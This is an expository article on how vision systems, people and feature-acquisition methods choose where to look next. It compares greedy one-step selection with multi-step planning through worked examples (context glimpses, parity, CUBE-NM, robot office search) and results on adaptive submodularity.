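# When choosing where to look becomes planning: one-step and multi-step glimpse selection

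## How a system chooses where to look

Glimpse selection is the problem of deciding what to look at next when a system can observe only part of a scene at a time. Psychologists study it in human eye movements. Engineers face it in robots and image-recognition software, and doctors face it whenever they order one test and wait for the result before ordering another. A glimpse is one limited observation, such as a fixation (a pause of the eye, usually a fraction of a second), a crop from a larger image, or a single measured feature like a blood value. The glimpse selector is the part of the system that chooses the next glimpse. Some selectors choose a glimpse only for its immediate benefit, while others also take into account the later glimpses it makes possible. Researchers disagree about which selectors should be described as planning.

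Human vision is sequential because the retina is uneven. Its centre, the fovea, resolves fine detail, but resolution drops steeply away from it, so most of the visual field is blurred. The eye makes up for this by moving 10,000 to 15,000 times an hour, or roughly three or four times a second, according to a University of Texas at Austin press release, *Researchers develop formulas to replicate optimal vision tracking strategies* (2005). Even with this blur, the optic nerve carries an estimated 10 to 100 million bits per second. *Computational Modelling of Visual Attention* (Itti and Koch, 2001) uses this estimate to explain why attention lets only a small part of the information through to short-term memory and awareness.

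Large AI models can take in only a limited amount of detail from each image, even though they have no fovea. According to Anthropic's *Vision* guide, Claude models divide an image into patches of 28 by 28 pixels, each of which becomes one visual token (a unit of model input), and the newer models accept at most 4,784 tokens per image. An image of 3840 by 2160 pixels would need 10,764 tokens, so the software first shrinks it to 2576 by 1449, which removes more than half the pixels. Google's *Media resolution* page gives a default of about 1,120 tokens per image for Gemini 3, with settings from 280 to 2,240, regardless of the image's content. A crop of 1000 by 1000 pixels uses only 1,296 tokens in a Claude model and needs no shrinking. Small print in a large image is therefore a reason to crop, which requires choosing where to crop.

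Systems that look in glimpses tend to share one design, which *FoAViS* (Hassler, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) traces to a 2014 system by Mnih and colleagues. A foveation module turns a chosen location into a glimpse, a backbone network encodes the glimpse, and a memory adds it to the earlier ones. A fixation policy, which is the glimpse selector, then picks the next location, and a task module uses the memory to produce the answer. Of the 24 models *FoAViS* compares, 16 learn the fixation policy from data. Most of the other eight choose the next location from a map of current uncertainty, attention or reconstruction error.

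### Looking where the score is highest

The simplest selector, saliency selection, scores every location and looks at the one with the highest score. Its best-known form is the saliency map in *A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis* (Itti, Koch and Niebur, 1998). The model filters an image for local contrast in brightness, colour and orientation at several scales, producing 42 feature maps. It boosts maps that contain a few strong peaks, damps maps with many similar ones, and adds them into a single map of how much each location stands out. A winner-take-all network then picks the highest peak, which in one street scene is an orange telephone box.

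Without a further rule, such a program would keep selecting the telephone box. Itti and colleagues therefore added inhibition of return, which suppresses each attended spot on the map for about 500 to 900 milliseconds so that attention moves to the next-highest peak. The program visits locations in roughly decreasing order of conspicuousness, without estimating what a closer look would reveal.

A saliency selector can score items on more than conspicuousness. In *From Visual Search to Movement Control*, Zhang and Cao (2026) add up three terms for each item on a display: how much it stands out, how well it matches the target, and how recently the target appeared there. They fitted the weights to 114,232 first fixations by people searching for a known target, and got −0.05 for standing out, 1.34 for the match and 2.09 for history. The odd-coloured item in these displays was always a distractor,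 so the near-zero weight can't be generalised to free viewing. But it shows that a selector can ignore conspicuousness entirely and still be a saliency selector in the sense used here, because it picks the item with the highest current score without predicting anything about the next glimpse.

One score of this kind needs more machinery. A belief is the set of probabilities that a system assigns to the possible states of the scene, given the glimpses so far. If $s$ is a possible state, $g$ a glimpse and $o$ what it showed, then after $t$ glimpses

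$$b(s)=P(s\mid g_1,o_1,\dots,g_t,o_t).$$

A new glimpse changes the belief by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s)=\frac{p(o\mid s,g)\,b(s)}{\sum_{s'}p(o\mid s',g)\,b(s')}.$$

The observation model $p(o\mid s,g)$ gives the probability that glimpse $g$ shows $o$ if the scene is in state $s$. Observing $o$ raises the probability of states that made it likely and lowers the probability of the others.

Suppose somebody has lost their keys. The keys are at the left end of a table with probability 0.40, at the right end with probability 0.35, or on a chair across the room, next to a bright red cushion, with probability 0.25. Looking straight at one place settles whether the keys are there but doesn't show the other two. Looking at the middle of the table shows both ends, slightly blurred. If the keys are at either end, this look reveals them nine times in ten, and it never gives a false sighting. If it reveals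 no keys, Bayes' rule gives new probabilities of about 12% for the left end, 11% for the right and 77% for the chair.

A saliency map would direct the first look to the red cushion. A searcher that goes by its belief would look at the left end of the table, where the keys are most likely to be. Vision scientists call this the maximum a posteriori (MAP) searcher. It uses an observation model to interpret the glimpses it has already taken, but chooses the next one using only the current probabilities. It would therefore not look at the middle of the table, where the keys certainly are not, even if that were the best place to look.

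### Predicting the next glimpse

In greedy, or myopic, selection, the system lists the possible results of each available glimpse. It uses the observation model to work out how likely each result is and what belief it would produce, then averages the values of those beliefs, weighted by likelihood. It takes the glimpse with the highest average.

In the keys example, suppose we score a belief by the chance of naming the right place after the look. Looking at the left end of the table finds the keys 40% of the time, and otherwise the best guess is the right end, which adds 35 points, for a total of 75%. Looking at the chair gives 65%. Looking at the middle of the table gives 92.5%, because it nearly always distinguishes the left end from the right, and seeing nothing there points to the chair.

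The commonest alternative measure is information gain, the expected drop in uncertainty about a stated target. Uncertainty here means entropy, $H(b)=-\sum_s b(s)\log_2 b(s)$, in bits, and the gain from a glimpse is

$$IG(g)=H(b)-\sum_o p(o\mid g)\,H(b_{g,o}),$$

where $b_{g,o}$ is the belief that would follow if glimpse $g$ showed $o$. The search for the keys begins with 1.56 bits of uncertainty. The middle of the table is worth 1.23 bits, the left end 0.97 and the chair 0.81, so the two measures agree on the winner. They can also part company. If something lies in one of four equally likely boxes, opening one box yields 0.81 bits, and learning which pair of boxes holds it yields a full bit, yet either way the chance of then naming the right box is one half. What a score measures is a separate matter from how far ahead it reaches, and that will be important later.

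Greedy selection looks only one step ahead, but it still requires prediction, and therefore an observation model. The sum in the formula runs over observations that nobody has made yet, and Yang, Wolpert and Lengyel (2016), in *Theoretical perspectives on active sensing*, describe the beliefs it averages over as "fictitious". They also write the same quantity as the total uncertainty about what the glimpse will show, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the state of the scene were known. This version avoids computing the fictitious beliefs, though it still needs predictions of the observations. It also explains why unpredictability alone is a poor guide. A television tuned to static is as unpredictable as anything in the room, but it would be just as unpredictable to someone who knew where the keys were, so the difference is zero.

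The standard example is the ideal searcher of Najemnik and Geisler (2005), in *Optimal eye movement strategies in visual search*. The task was to find a faint striped patch at one of 85 possible positions in a field of visual noise with the statistics of natural scenes. Najemnik and Geisler first measured how well an observer could detect the patch at 25 positions across the visual field while looking straight ahead. The resulting visibility map describes how detection falls off with distance from the fovea, and it serves as the searcher's observation model. After each fixation the searcher updates the probability $p_i(T)$ that the target is at position $i$. If the largest of these passes a threshold, the search ends. Otherwise the next fixation goes to

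$$k_{T+1}=\arg\max_k\sum_i p_i(T)\,p(C\mid i,k),$$

where $p(C\mid i,k)$ is the probability of correctly locating the target after fixating $k$, if the target is really at $i$.

Under this rule, the searcher sometimes fixates the most likely position and sometimes the empty space in the middle of a cluster of good candidates. Occasionally it makes a long jump to an unlikely region to rule it out, then comes back. It seldom revisits a spot it has just inspected, because the probabilities there have dropped. Inhibition of return, which Itti and colleagues had to add as a separate mechanism, therefore results from the searcher updating its belief about where the target is.

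People needed nearly as few fixations as the ideal searcher, but this hardly shows that they used its strategy, because the MAP searcher was only 0.5 to 2 fixations slower than the ideal. The two main observers were also the study's own authors, though a third who did not know its aims did about as well. The locations of the fixations are better evidence, because people and the ideal searcher both favoured a ring about 5 degrees from the centre of the display, and the MAP searcher did not. Later studies found evidence against the ideal searcher as a model of people. Morvan and Maloney (2012), in *Human Visual Search Does Not Maximize the Post-Saccadic Probability of Identifying Targets*, gave people three objects to search and varied their spacing or size so that the best strategy changed abruptly at a critical value. None of the observers changed strategy. In *Human visual search follows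 a suboptimal Bayesian strategy*, a searcher with limits on memory and on the length and accuracy of its eye movements predicted human fixations better than the unconstrained ideal.

### Valuing several glimpses together

The ideal searcher chooses the look that would be best if it were the last. With two looks left, a different first look may be better. For example, suppose a shelf has four compartments that hold the target with probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and each look covers two neighbouring compartments. A greedy selector starts with the middle pair, which finds the target 60% of the time. Its second look can add only one end, which raises the total to 80%. A selector that plans both looks together takes the left half and then the right half, which finds the target 50% of the time on the first look and 100% of the time over both.

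This is sequence selection, which Hoppe and Rothkopf (2019), in *Multi-step planning of eye movements in visual search*, treated as a third strategy alongside the MAP searcher and the ideal searcher. They tested people on shapes where one or two fixations were possible. They also noted that every model of eye-movement choice they had reviewed, including the ideal searcher, planned at most one step ahead.

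Open-loop selection values a list of glimpses fixed in advance, while closed-loop selection values a branching plan, in which the second glimpse depends on what the first one shows. The distinction hardly matters on the shelf, where the first look either ends the search or leaves one obvious thing to do, but it matters a great deal in diagnosis, where an early test is often run to decide which test to run next. Branching also takes a lot of computation. Sengupta (2026), in *Depth or Description?*, estimates that with $n$ possible glimpses and $m$ possible results for each, the work of looking $h$ steps ahead grows roughly as $(nm)^h$. Fifty glimpses with two results each make 100 cases at one step and a million at three.

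### Policy, budget and planning depth

A policy is the rule that turns what a system has seen into its next glimpse, $g_{t+1}=\pi(b_t)$. The rule can take any form, including a formula that the system evaluates for each glimpse, a tree search, or a neural network that maps the contents of the system's memory directly to a location.

The budget $B$ is the maximum number of glimpses, so the number taken, $T$, satisfies $T\le B$. Aronsson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients*, call such a limit a hard budget. They contrast it with a soft budget, where each glimpse carries a penalty and the system stops when another glimpse is no longer worth its penalty. Planning depth $h$ is the number of glimpses, including the next one, that the selector considers when choosing where to look next, with $1\le h\le B$. Greedy selection has $h=1$.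 For example, a selector with a budget of four and a depth of one takes four glimpses, choosing each as if it were the last. With a depth of two, it evaluates pairs of glimpses, takes the first glimpse of the best pair, and then uses what it saw to evaluate pairs again.

All of these pieces fit into one mathematical framework, the partially observable Markov decision process. It has a hidden state of the world, a set of actions, rules for how the state changes, observations that depend on the state, and rewards. The decision-maker never sees the state directly and must act on a belief about it. Rothkopf and Hayhoe (2025), in *Computational elements of natural vision*, use the framework for gaze in everyday tasks such as crossing rough ground, where the walker's own movements keep changing the state. Choosing glimpses in a still image is simpler because looking at a photograph does not change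 it. *Active Feature Acquisition With Incomplete Training Data* (2026) uses the same simplification for choosing which features to measure. Since the hidden values stay fixed, the record of measured features and their values can serve as a fully visible state, which changes only when the system measures another feature. The problem is still too large to solve exactly when there are many glimpses to choose from, which is why greedy rules are so common in practice.

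### What would make it planning

The framework defines the best policy but not which policies count as planning. Hoppe and Rothkopf borrow a textbook definition of planning as "considering possible future situations before they are actually experienced", then restate it as taking future rewards into account in the present choice. The two definitions usually agree, but they can classify glimpse selectors differently. The ideal searcher meets only the first, because it considers every result the next fixation might bring but ignores all reward beyond that fixation. The reverse can be true of a neural network trained on whole searches, whose first look may be good because of what comes later, even though the network computes no future situation when it chooses.

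Three things could turn selection into planning: a longer horizon, an internal model that the system uses while choosing, or training that rewards early glimpses for later success. There are four views on which of them does.

On the horizon view, a selector plans when the value it gives the present glimpse takes into account at least one later glimpse. Aronsson and Haghir Chehreghani draw the line between myopic and non-myopic selection in the same place. The simulation view also requires the selector to run its observation model forward through glimpses not yet taken, which rules out a trained habit (a learned mapping from past glimpses to the next one) however well it performs. On the training view, learning from whole sequences is enough. *AFABench* (2025), a benchmark for choosing which features to measure, uses the term in a way that fits this view, describing reinforcement learning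 as a way to learn non-myopic policies. The score view, which draws on Sengupta's results, is that much of the apparent need for lookahead comes from scoring the wrong thing. A context glimpse carries no information about the answer but shows which later glimpse will. A one-step score on the answer therefore gives it no value, while a one-step score on the hidden cause behind the observations can rank it first.

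## Where one-step and multi-step choices differ

On many problems, a greedy selector picks the same glimpses as one that evaluates whole sequences, and it uses far less computation. Looking further ahead helps only when a glimpse is more valuable for the later glimpses it leads to than for the information it provides immediately. Identifying those cases requires an exact definition of a glimpse's value at each planning depth.

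### The value of a glimpse at depth h

Let $V_0(b)$ be the value of stopping now and answering from the belief $b$, for example the probability that the best guess is right. Let $c(g)$ be the cost of glimpse $g$, in the same units. With $h$ glimpses in view, the value $Q_h$ of taking $g$ next and the value $V_h$ of the belief itself are

$$Q_h(b,g)=-c(g)+\sum_o p(o\mid g,b)\,V_{h-1}(b_{g,o}),$$

$$V_h(b)=\max\Big\{V_0(b),\ \max_g Q_h(b,g)\Big\}.$$

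Here $p(o\mid g,b)$ is the probability, under the current belief, that $g$ will show $o$, and $b_{g,o}$ is the belief that would follow. *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (Aronsson, Rahbar and Haghir Chehreghani, 2025) uses this form for choosing which features to measure. Aronsson and Haghir Chehreghani write it in an equivalent form, with losses to minimise.

At depth one, only $V_0$ appears inside the sum, so the rule is greedy selection with a penalty for looking. At depth two, for each possible glimpse, the selector finds the value of the best next action (looking once more or stopping) after each possible result, then averages these values over the results. Because the maximum over next actions is inside the sum, the second glimpse can depend on the result of the first. Moving the maximum outside the sum would force the same second glimpse after every result, making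 the selection open-loop.

Aronsson and Haghir Chehreghani define a depth-$h$ policy from this recursion. After $t$ glimpses out of a budget of $B$, the policy computes $Q$ at depth $\min\{h,B-t\}$, so it never plans past the end of the budget. It takes the best action and then replans from the new belief. Only $h=B$, which they call maximally non-myopic, guarantees the best possible policy on every problem, because nobody knows in advance how many glimpses may pass before an early one becomes useful.

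Planning more steps ahead can make a selector perform worse, even though the computed value $V_h$ never falls as $h$ grows, since a deeper plan can always stop early. Sengupta proves this with a small example that has five yes-or-no features, free glimpses and a budget of four. The depth-two policy is right in 29 of 29 weighted cases, and the depth-three policy in only 28. Both depths are shorter than the budget, so each policy chooses its first glimpse as if the answer were due sooner than it is, and in this example the shorter horizon happens to lead to a better first glimpse.

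### A glimpse that is worth nothing by itself

Suppose the answer to a question is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An image has two patches, A and B, one showing the answer and the other showing a 0 or 1 chosen by a coin flip. A third patch, C, shows which of the two has the answer, and it is equally likely to be A or B.

Looking at A gives the right answer 75% of the time, because A shows the answer half the time and otherwise shows a coin flip that matches the answer half the time. It reduces the uncertainty about the answer from 1 bit to 0.811 bits, a gain of 0.189 bits. B gives the same accuracy and the same gain. C alone gives no information about the answer, so the best guess after looking at it is still right 50% of the time and the gain is 0 bits. A greedy selector therefore starts with A or B, whether it maximizes accuracy or information gain.

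If the selector starts with A and has one glimpse left, looking at either B or C leaves its accuracy at 75%. A and B agree half the time, and their shared bit must then be the answer, since one of them is showing it. When they disagree, the selector has to guess. If it looks at C instead, half the time C shows that A has the answer. Otherwise C shows that A was a coin flip, and the selector again has to guess. In both cases, the accuracy is the average of 100% and 50%.

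A selector with a planning depth of two works out what it would do after each possible result of C. The result indicates either A or B, and the selector would then look there and find the answer. Starting with C therefore gives it a 100% chance of answering correctly.

| First glimpse | Accuracy at depth one | Information at depth one | Accuracy at depth two | Information at depth two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
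| A | 75% | 0.189 bits | 75% | 0.5 bits |
| B | 75% | 0.189 bits | 75% | 0.5 bits |
| C | 50% | 0 bits | 100% | 1 bit |

The ranking reverses between depth one and depth two, but seeing this requires a branching plan, in which the second glimpse depends on what the first one shows. A selector that compared fixed pairs of glimpses would also look two glimpses ahead, but it would rate A and B, A and C, and B and C equally, because each pair gives 75%.

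A larger budget helps the greedy selector if it scores glimpses by information, but not if it scores them by accuracy and each glimpse carries a penalty. With three glimpses, the information-based selector always gets the right answer, because after A either remaining patch is worth another 0.311 bits. It needs 2.5 glimpses on average to be certain, against 2 for the selector that starts with C. The accuracy-based selector never exceeds 75% accuracy, however large the budget, because no single glimpse after A raises its accuracy and so it stops there. With a penalty of $c$ per glimpse, a depth-two selector scores starting with C at $1-2c$ and starting with A at $0.75-c$, so it chooses C whenever $c$ is below 0.25. When $c$ is above 0.25, it is best to guess without looking.

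The gap widens as the number of patches grows. Suppose C points to one of $n$ patches and all the others show coin flips. Looking at one patch gives an accuracy of $\tfrac12+\tfrac1{2n}$, and a second look at another patch, or at C, does not change this. With ten patches and two glimpses, greedy selection reaches 55%, while starting with C still reaches 100%. Aronsson, Rahbar and Haghir Chehreghani use a similar case to explain the advantage of choosing features one at a time. An adaptive policy needs only two features, while a fixed set would have to include the indicator and every feature it might point to.

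This can also happen when the first glimpse is somewhat informative. *BRiG-AFA* (2026) describes the same difficulty with context features that are weak predictors. *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* (2021) makes the more general point that the best sequence may include a smaller immediate gain to allow larger gains later, whereas a greedy rule always selects the largest immediate gain. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed such a rule in 1956, which was to always run the experiment with the largest expected gain in information.

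Costs alone can also make one-step and multi-step choices differ. Aronsson and Haghir Chehreghani give the example of a low-cost feature that reveals whether an expensive one is needed. A greedy selector may acquire the expensive feature every time because it is more informative, even when the low-cost feature would have shown it was unnecessary. They expect greedy selection to be optimal or close to it when the benefits of different features simply add up.

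### Parity

A parity problem gives the greedy selector no basis for choosing, whereas the example with A, B and C gives it a misleading one. The parity of a set of bits is whether the number of ones is odd or even. If the answer is the parity of three independent fair bits, someone who knows two of them still can't predict it better than chance, because the third is equally likely to keep the parity the same or flip it. When each glimpse reveals one bit, one or two glimpses give 0 bits of information about the answer, and three give 1 bit.

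Sengupta works this out with noise and costs included. A right answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and declining to answer 0, so a coin-flip guess is worth nothing. Suppose that glimpse $i$ misreads its bit with probability $p_i$, and that the answer itself flips with probability $q$. Let

$$r=(1-2q)(1-2p_1)(1-2p_2)(1-2p_3).$$

At a depth of two, the best plan is to stop at once, which has a value of 0. At a depth of three, the value is $\max\{0,|r|-3c\}$. If each glimpse misreads its bit one time in ten and the answer itself is noiseless, $r$ is 0.512, so looking is worthwhile when the cost per glimpse, $c$, is below about 0.17. A depth-two selector would still stop at once if $c$ were a thousandth of that.

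The general theorem does not assume a particular noise model. If no set of fewer than $k$ observations changes the probabilities of the answer, then every selector with a planning depth below $k$ initially values looking no higher than stopping. Conversely, if some fixed set of $k$ glimpses has a higher net value than stopping, every selector of depth $k$ or more initially values looking above stopping. If the system must use its whole budget, a selector with depth below $k$ rates the relevant bits and any irrelevant ones equally when it picks its first glimpse.

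Sengupta also combines parity with a context glimpse. The context glimpse reveals which of two blocks of $k$ bits matters, and the answer is the parity of that block. When $k \geq 2$, no single glimpse gives any information about the answer, and the right plan needs a depth of $k+1$, with one glimpse for the context and one for each bit in the block. With two bits per block, no noise and a penalty of 0.03 per glimpse, that plan is worth 0.91, compared with 0.44 for the best list of glimpses fixed in advance.

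The depth a selector needs therefore depends on how many glimpses must be combined before any of them is useful. Adding a hundred irrelevant patches to the A, B and C example would make the search longer, but a depth of two would still be enough.

### When greedy choice is good enough

Greedy selection has a guaranteed minimum performance when glimpses have diminishing returns. On the shelf in the previous section, for example, a look at two compartments adds less if an earlier look has already covered one of them, and earlier looks never make it add more. A function of sets is called submodular when adding an item to a small set helps at least as much as adding the same item to a larger set that contains it. For such functions, if extra items also never do harm, the greedy choice of $k$ items achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value. On the shelf, it achieved 80%.

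That result is about choosing a set in advance. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, extend it to choices that depend on earlier results. Let $\psi$ be the record of the glimpses taken so far and what they showed, and let $\Delta(g\mid\psi)$ be the expected gain from adding glimpse $g$. The score is adaptive submodular if

$$\Delta(g\mid\psi)\ \ge\ \Delta(g\mid\psi')\quad\text{whenever }\psi'\text{ contains }\psi.$$

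This means that nothing the system could see would raise the gain it expects from $g$. If the expected gain is also never negative, a greedy selector with $k$ glimpses achieves at least 63% of what the best adaptive policy achieves with $k$.

Suppose the best policy would finish a distance $D$ above the greedy selector's present score. Its $k$ glimpses must together add at least $D$ to that score, and under diminishing returns none of them will ever add more than it would now. At least one glimpse must therefore add $D/k$ or more now, and the greedy selector takes one at least that good. Each greedy glimpse closes at least a $k$-th of the remaining gap, so after $k$ of them the gap has shrunk to at most $(1-1/k)^k$ of its original size, a fraction that is always below $1/e$. The greedy selector is therefore guaranteed at least 63% of the best policy's score. If it gets twice as many glimpses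 as the best policy, it is guaranteed at least 86%. If a poor observation model means that each choice is only sure to be half as good as the best single glimpse, the guarantee falls from 63% to 39%.

The guarantee is looser when the aim is to reach a fixed standard with as few glimpses as possible. If $Q$ is the total benefit required, measured in whole units, Golovin and Krause originally claimed that greedy selection needs at most $1+\ln Q$ times as many glimpses as the best policy. In 2017 Nan and Saligrama found a flaw in the proof, and the corrected factor is $(1+\ln Q)^2$. According to *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2024), a later proof reduces it to $4(1+\ln Q)$. For $Q=100$ the last two factors are about 31 and 22, so they are little help in predicting how a greedy selector would do in practice.

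Context glimpses violate the diminishing-returns condition. Before any look at C, looking at patch A raises accuracy by 25 points, from 50% to 75%. Once a look at C has identified A as the informative patch, looking at A raises accuracy by 50 points, and the information gained from it rises from 0.189 bits to 1 bit. The theorem's conclusion also fails, because the greedy selector with its two glimpses gains 25 points over a blind guess, while the best policy gains 50. Greedy selection therefore achieves half of the possible gain, less than the 63% that diminishing returns would have guaranteed. With $n$ patches it achieves only $1/n$ of the possible gain, so no fixed fraction is guaranteed.

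Golovin and Krause describe the excluded cases as those with synergies between items. Their extreme example is a treasure hunt, in which groups of items jointly encode the treasure's location. They use it to prove that without diminishing returns, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a modest fraction of the best result on every problem, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. So looking further ahead works when the glimpses that depend on each other are few enough to search through, but it doesn't overcome the weakness of greedy selection in general.

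Whether returns diminish depends on the score and the starting probabilities as well as the task. Information gain about the answer has diminishing returns only in some problems. *Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) proves that choosing greedily by information gain is close to optimal for certain problems with noisy observations, provided the possible results remain distinct enough despite the noise. If they don't, the greedy policy can fail to pick informative tests. A different one-step score might give C a positive value from the start, which is the idea behind latent scores.

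### A benchmark with a known gap

*AFABench* introduces CUBE-NM, a task that enlarges the A, B and C example and allows an exact comparison. It extends an older task, CUBE, in which a system has to tell eight classes apart by measuring features one at a time. Each class sets three neighbouring features to a pattern of zeros and ones, and all the other features are 0.5. CUBE-NM has $n$ blocks of ten such features and one context feature that identifies the active block. In the version without noise, every feature in the other blocks is 0.5 whatever the class.

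The best policy measures the context first, then the seventh feature of the active block. One possible reading of that feature identifies the class; another leaves two candidates, which one more measurement separates; and a reading of 0.5 leaves five. For two of those five, measuring the block's second feature is then enough to identify the class; the other three need one more measurement. The policy takes an average of 2.25 measurements within the block, or 3.25 including the context.

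A selector that goes by information about the class has no reason to start with the context, which is independent of the class. It picks a feature that would be informative if its block were active, and tries that feature in one block after another until it gets a reading other than 0.5 or runs out of blocks. If the feature reads something other than 0.5 with probability $p$ in the active block, this stage takes on average

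$$p\,\frac{n+1}{2}+(1-p)\,n$$

measurements. For the first stage $p$ is 3/8. With three blocks the stage takes 2.6 measurements, and the selector may still need further stages to settle the class. Adding up the stages, the theorem gives an expected total of

$$\frac{13(2n+1)}{16}$$

for greedy selection, against 3.25 for the best policy whenever $n$ is at least 2. With a single block, where the context is pointless, the two are almost equal at 2.44 and 2.25. At $n=3$ greedy selection needs 5.69 measurements and the best policy 3.25. (The paper's discussion of the theorem attaches these two figures to the wrong policies, but the formula and the proof are clear.) The greedy selector does win when it is lucky. It can hit the right feature in the right block first time and finish after one measurement, which the best policy never does, but in the worst case it needs $3n$ measurements against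 4.

For large $n$, the formula overstates how poorly greedy selection performs. The proof assumes, without comparing their gains, that the selector always chooses the next block over the context. Measuring the context gains no information at the start, but, like C after a look at A, it becomes informative once some blocks have read 0.5, because the class is then less certain in the untried blocks than in the tried ones. With three blocks, after one reading of 0.5, the context is worth 0.14 bits and the next block 0.44, so the assumption holds. With ten blocks, after three such readings, the context is worth 0.123 bits and the next block 0.116. A selector that computed its gains exactly would measure the context at that point, and its total would stop growing linearly with $n$.

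### What depth costs

In CUBE-NM, searching two steps ahead is enough to choose the context first. With three blocks, the context followed by one well-chosen feature yields 1.30 bits about the class, while the best pair of measurements that starts within a block yields 0.78 bits. A search at that depth takes little computation, but the number of cases grows quickly with depth. Three blocks make 31 features with three possible readings each, so Sengupta's estimate of $(nm)^h$ gives 93 cases at depth one, about 8,600 at depth two, and about 800,000 at depth three. Depth four, which covers the longest run of measurements the best policy needs, has about 75 million.

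A compromise is to branch over every glimpse only at the first step, and to value each one by assuming that a simple rule makes all the later choices. The work then grows as $nm^h$, because only the possible results still multiply at each step. At depth four in the same task, that is about 2,500 cases instead of 75 million. How well this works depends on the simple rule. Greedy selection is good enough in the A, B and C example, because once C has indicated a patch, a greedy selector looks at it, and C gets its full value of 100%. It doesn't help in the three-bit parity problem, because after the first bit a greedy selector finds no gain in either of the others and stops, so the first bit again appears to be worth nothing.

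## The view that planning is a matter of how far ahead a choice looks

On the horizon view, a selector plans when the prospect of later glimpses affects the one it takes now. Take the shelf with four compartments, and suppose a selector starts with the middle pair when it has one look left. If it starts with the left half when it has two, it is choosing its first look partly for the sake of the second. If it still starts with the middle pair, it isn't. Hoppe and Rothkopf make the same distinction, calling a policy myopic "if only the immediate reward is taken into account". They use "horizon" to mean the planning depth.

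The best argument for this definition is that people can test it by watching where a selector looks. The number of looks to follow can change a planned first look but not a greedy one, and Hoppe and Rothkopf built their experiment on human searchers around this difference. The test needs no theory of how the selector works, so the same definition covers an eye, a robot that builds search trees, and a neural network that nobody understands. The definition also yields a number with practical consequences, as the example with patches A, B and C showed.

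An observer can tell from a selector's choices how far ahead it looks only on problems where looking further would change those choices, and on many problems it wouldn't. The observer also needs to know what the selector's score measures. A selector that chooses the context glimpse C first may be looking two steps ahead, or it may be using a one-step score that gives C some value of its own.

### How long a horizon

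According to *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), planning two steps ahead is enough to give value to a context glimpse like the one in CUBE-NM, provided that every block contains at least one informative feature. In general, as the parity problems showed, the horizon must cover the smallest set of glimpses that is informative as a whole, and falling one step short can greatly lower the score. In Sengupta's simulations of parity with a context glimpse, planning over the full horizon scored 0.44 more per case than planning one step less, where a right answer scored 1. Across 16 noisy versions of CUBE-NM, going from two steps to three added only 0.04.

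No fixed horizon is long enough for every problem. Hassoon and Dredze (2026) prove this in *Capability-Gated Planning* with actions that reveal nothing themselves but make a later measurement possible, such as building an instrument. In their example, the answer is yes or no, and two tests each cost 1. The weak test is always available, but the exact test only becomes available after a chain of $d+1$ preparations. A selector that ranks actions by the information they can yield within $d$ steps can't distinguish the first preparation from a useless expense, so it keeps repeating the weak test.

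Suppose $d$ is 2, each preparation costs 1, and the weak test is right 55% of the time. The selector needs about 225 weak tests on average to become 99% sure. A selector with a four-step horizon would make the three preparations and run the exact test, for a total cost of 4. If the weak test is right only 50.5% of the time, the average rises to about 22,500, and it grows without limit as the test gets weaker. Hassoon and Dredze constructed these problems to make short horizons fail, and they don't claim that real investigations often contain such long chains. A still image contains none, because software can crop any part of it at any time. But a robot may have to open a door and then a cupboard before it can see what is inside.

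A selector of depth one is greedy however large its budget, but some methods are harder to classify. AACO, for example, estimates from similar past cases which group of unmeasured features would help most, measures one feature from that group, and then starts again. Later features influence its choice, but Aronsson and Haghir Chehreghani assign it no planning depth because it evaluates the group as a fixed list and ignores how one result might change the next choice. In Sengupta's tests on CUBE-NM, AACO never measured the context first, because it picks the feature from its best group that helps most on its own, and the context is useless without other features.

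### Searching an office for a small object

*A non-myopic approach to visual search* (Vogel and Murphy, 2007) tested the effect of the horizon with a simulated robot looking for an object in an office. The robot stood in the middle of the room with a camera that could turn and zoom. Vogel and Murphy divided the circle around it into seven slices and each slice into four quadrants. Zoomed out, the camera covered a whole slice, and its detector fired 85% of the time if the target was there and 15% of the time if it wasn't. Zoomed in, it covered one quadrant, with rates of 95% and 5%. Stopping at the right quadrant earned 200 points, stopping at the right slice but not the right quadrant earned 100, and stopping at the wrong slice lost 300. Every other action lost 1 point. Before each action, the program built a new search tree, $h$ actions deep, from its current belief.

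Vogel and Murphy ran each version in 20 random worlds, for up to 100 steps. With $h=1$, the robot stopped at the right slice about 80% of the time but did not find the right quadrant. With $h=3$, it always found the right slice, found the right quadrant about 80% of the time, and took fewer actions. A robot that scanned the quadrants in a fixed order, always zoomed in, did much worse than the robot with $h=3$. The longer horizon raised computing time from 0.5 to 27 seconds per decision.

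However, these horizons count actions, and one glimpse can take several actions. Zooming in, running the detector and stopping are three actions but only one glimpse followed by an answer, and a greedy selector as described earlier already looks that far ahead. At $h=1$ the robot can't value any glimpse, since only stopping earns points. It stops as soon as stopping is worth more than losing another point, which happens with the camera zoomed out when it is about 75% sure of the slice. This would explain both the 80% and the failure to find the quadrant. The experiment shows that a robot must look far enough ahead to take a glimpse's benefit into account, but not that it must plan several glimpses together.

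A second experiment tested indirect search. The target was a small object that always lay next to a big one, like keys beside a computer monitor. The robot had a separate detector for each object, and the big object's was more reliable. Only finding the small object earned points. Performance again improved on every measure as the horizon grew, and the robot looked for the big object first. Programmers had specified this order in earlier systems, but here it followed from the expected rewards. However, a one-step score based on information would also have given some credit to looking for the big object, because knowing exactly where it is leaves at most two slices for the small one. In this respect it differs from C, which is a pure context glimpse.

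### What to add up over the horizon

A selector with a long horizon still needs a quantity to add up over it. Ahmad and Yu (2013), in *Active Sensing as Bayes-Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, use the total cost of a search,

$$c\,\tau+c_s\,n+\mathbf 1[\text{wrong answer}],$$

where $\tau$ is the number of time steps and $n$ the number of times the gaze moves to another location. The prices $c$ and $c_s$ are relative to a wrong answer, which costs 1. Their controller, C-DAC, works out the expected cost to the end of the search for every belief and gaze position. It starts with the cost of stopping at once and revises the figures repeatedly until they settle. At each step it takes the action with the lowest expected cost, which may be to stay, to move or to answer.

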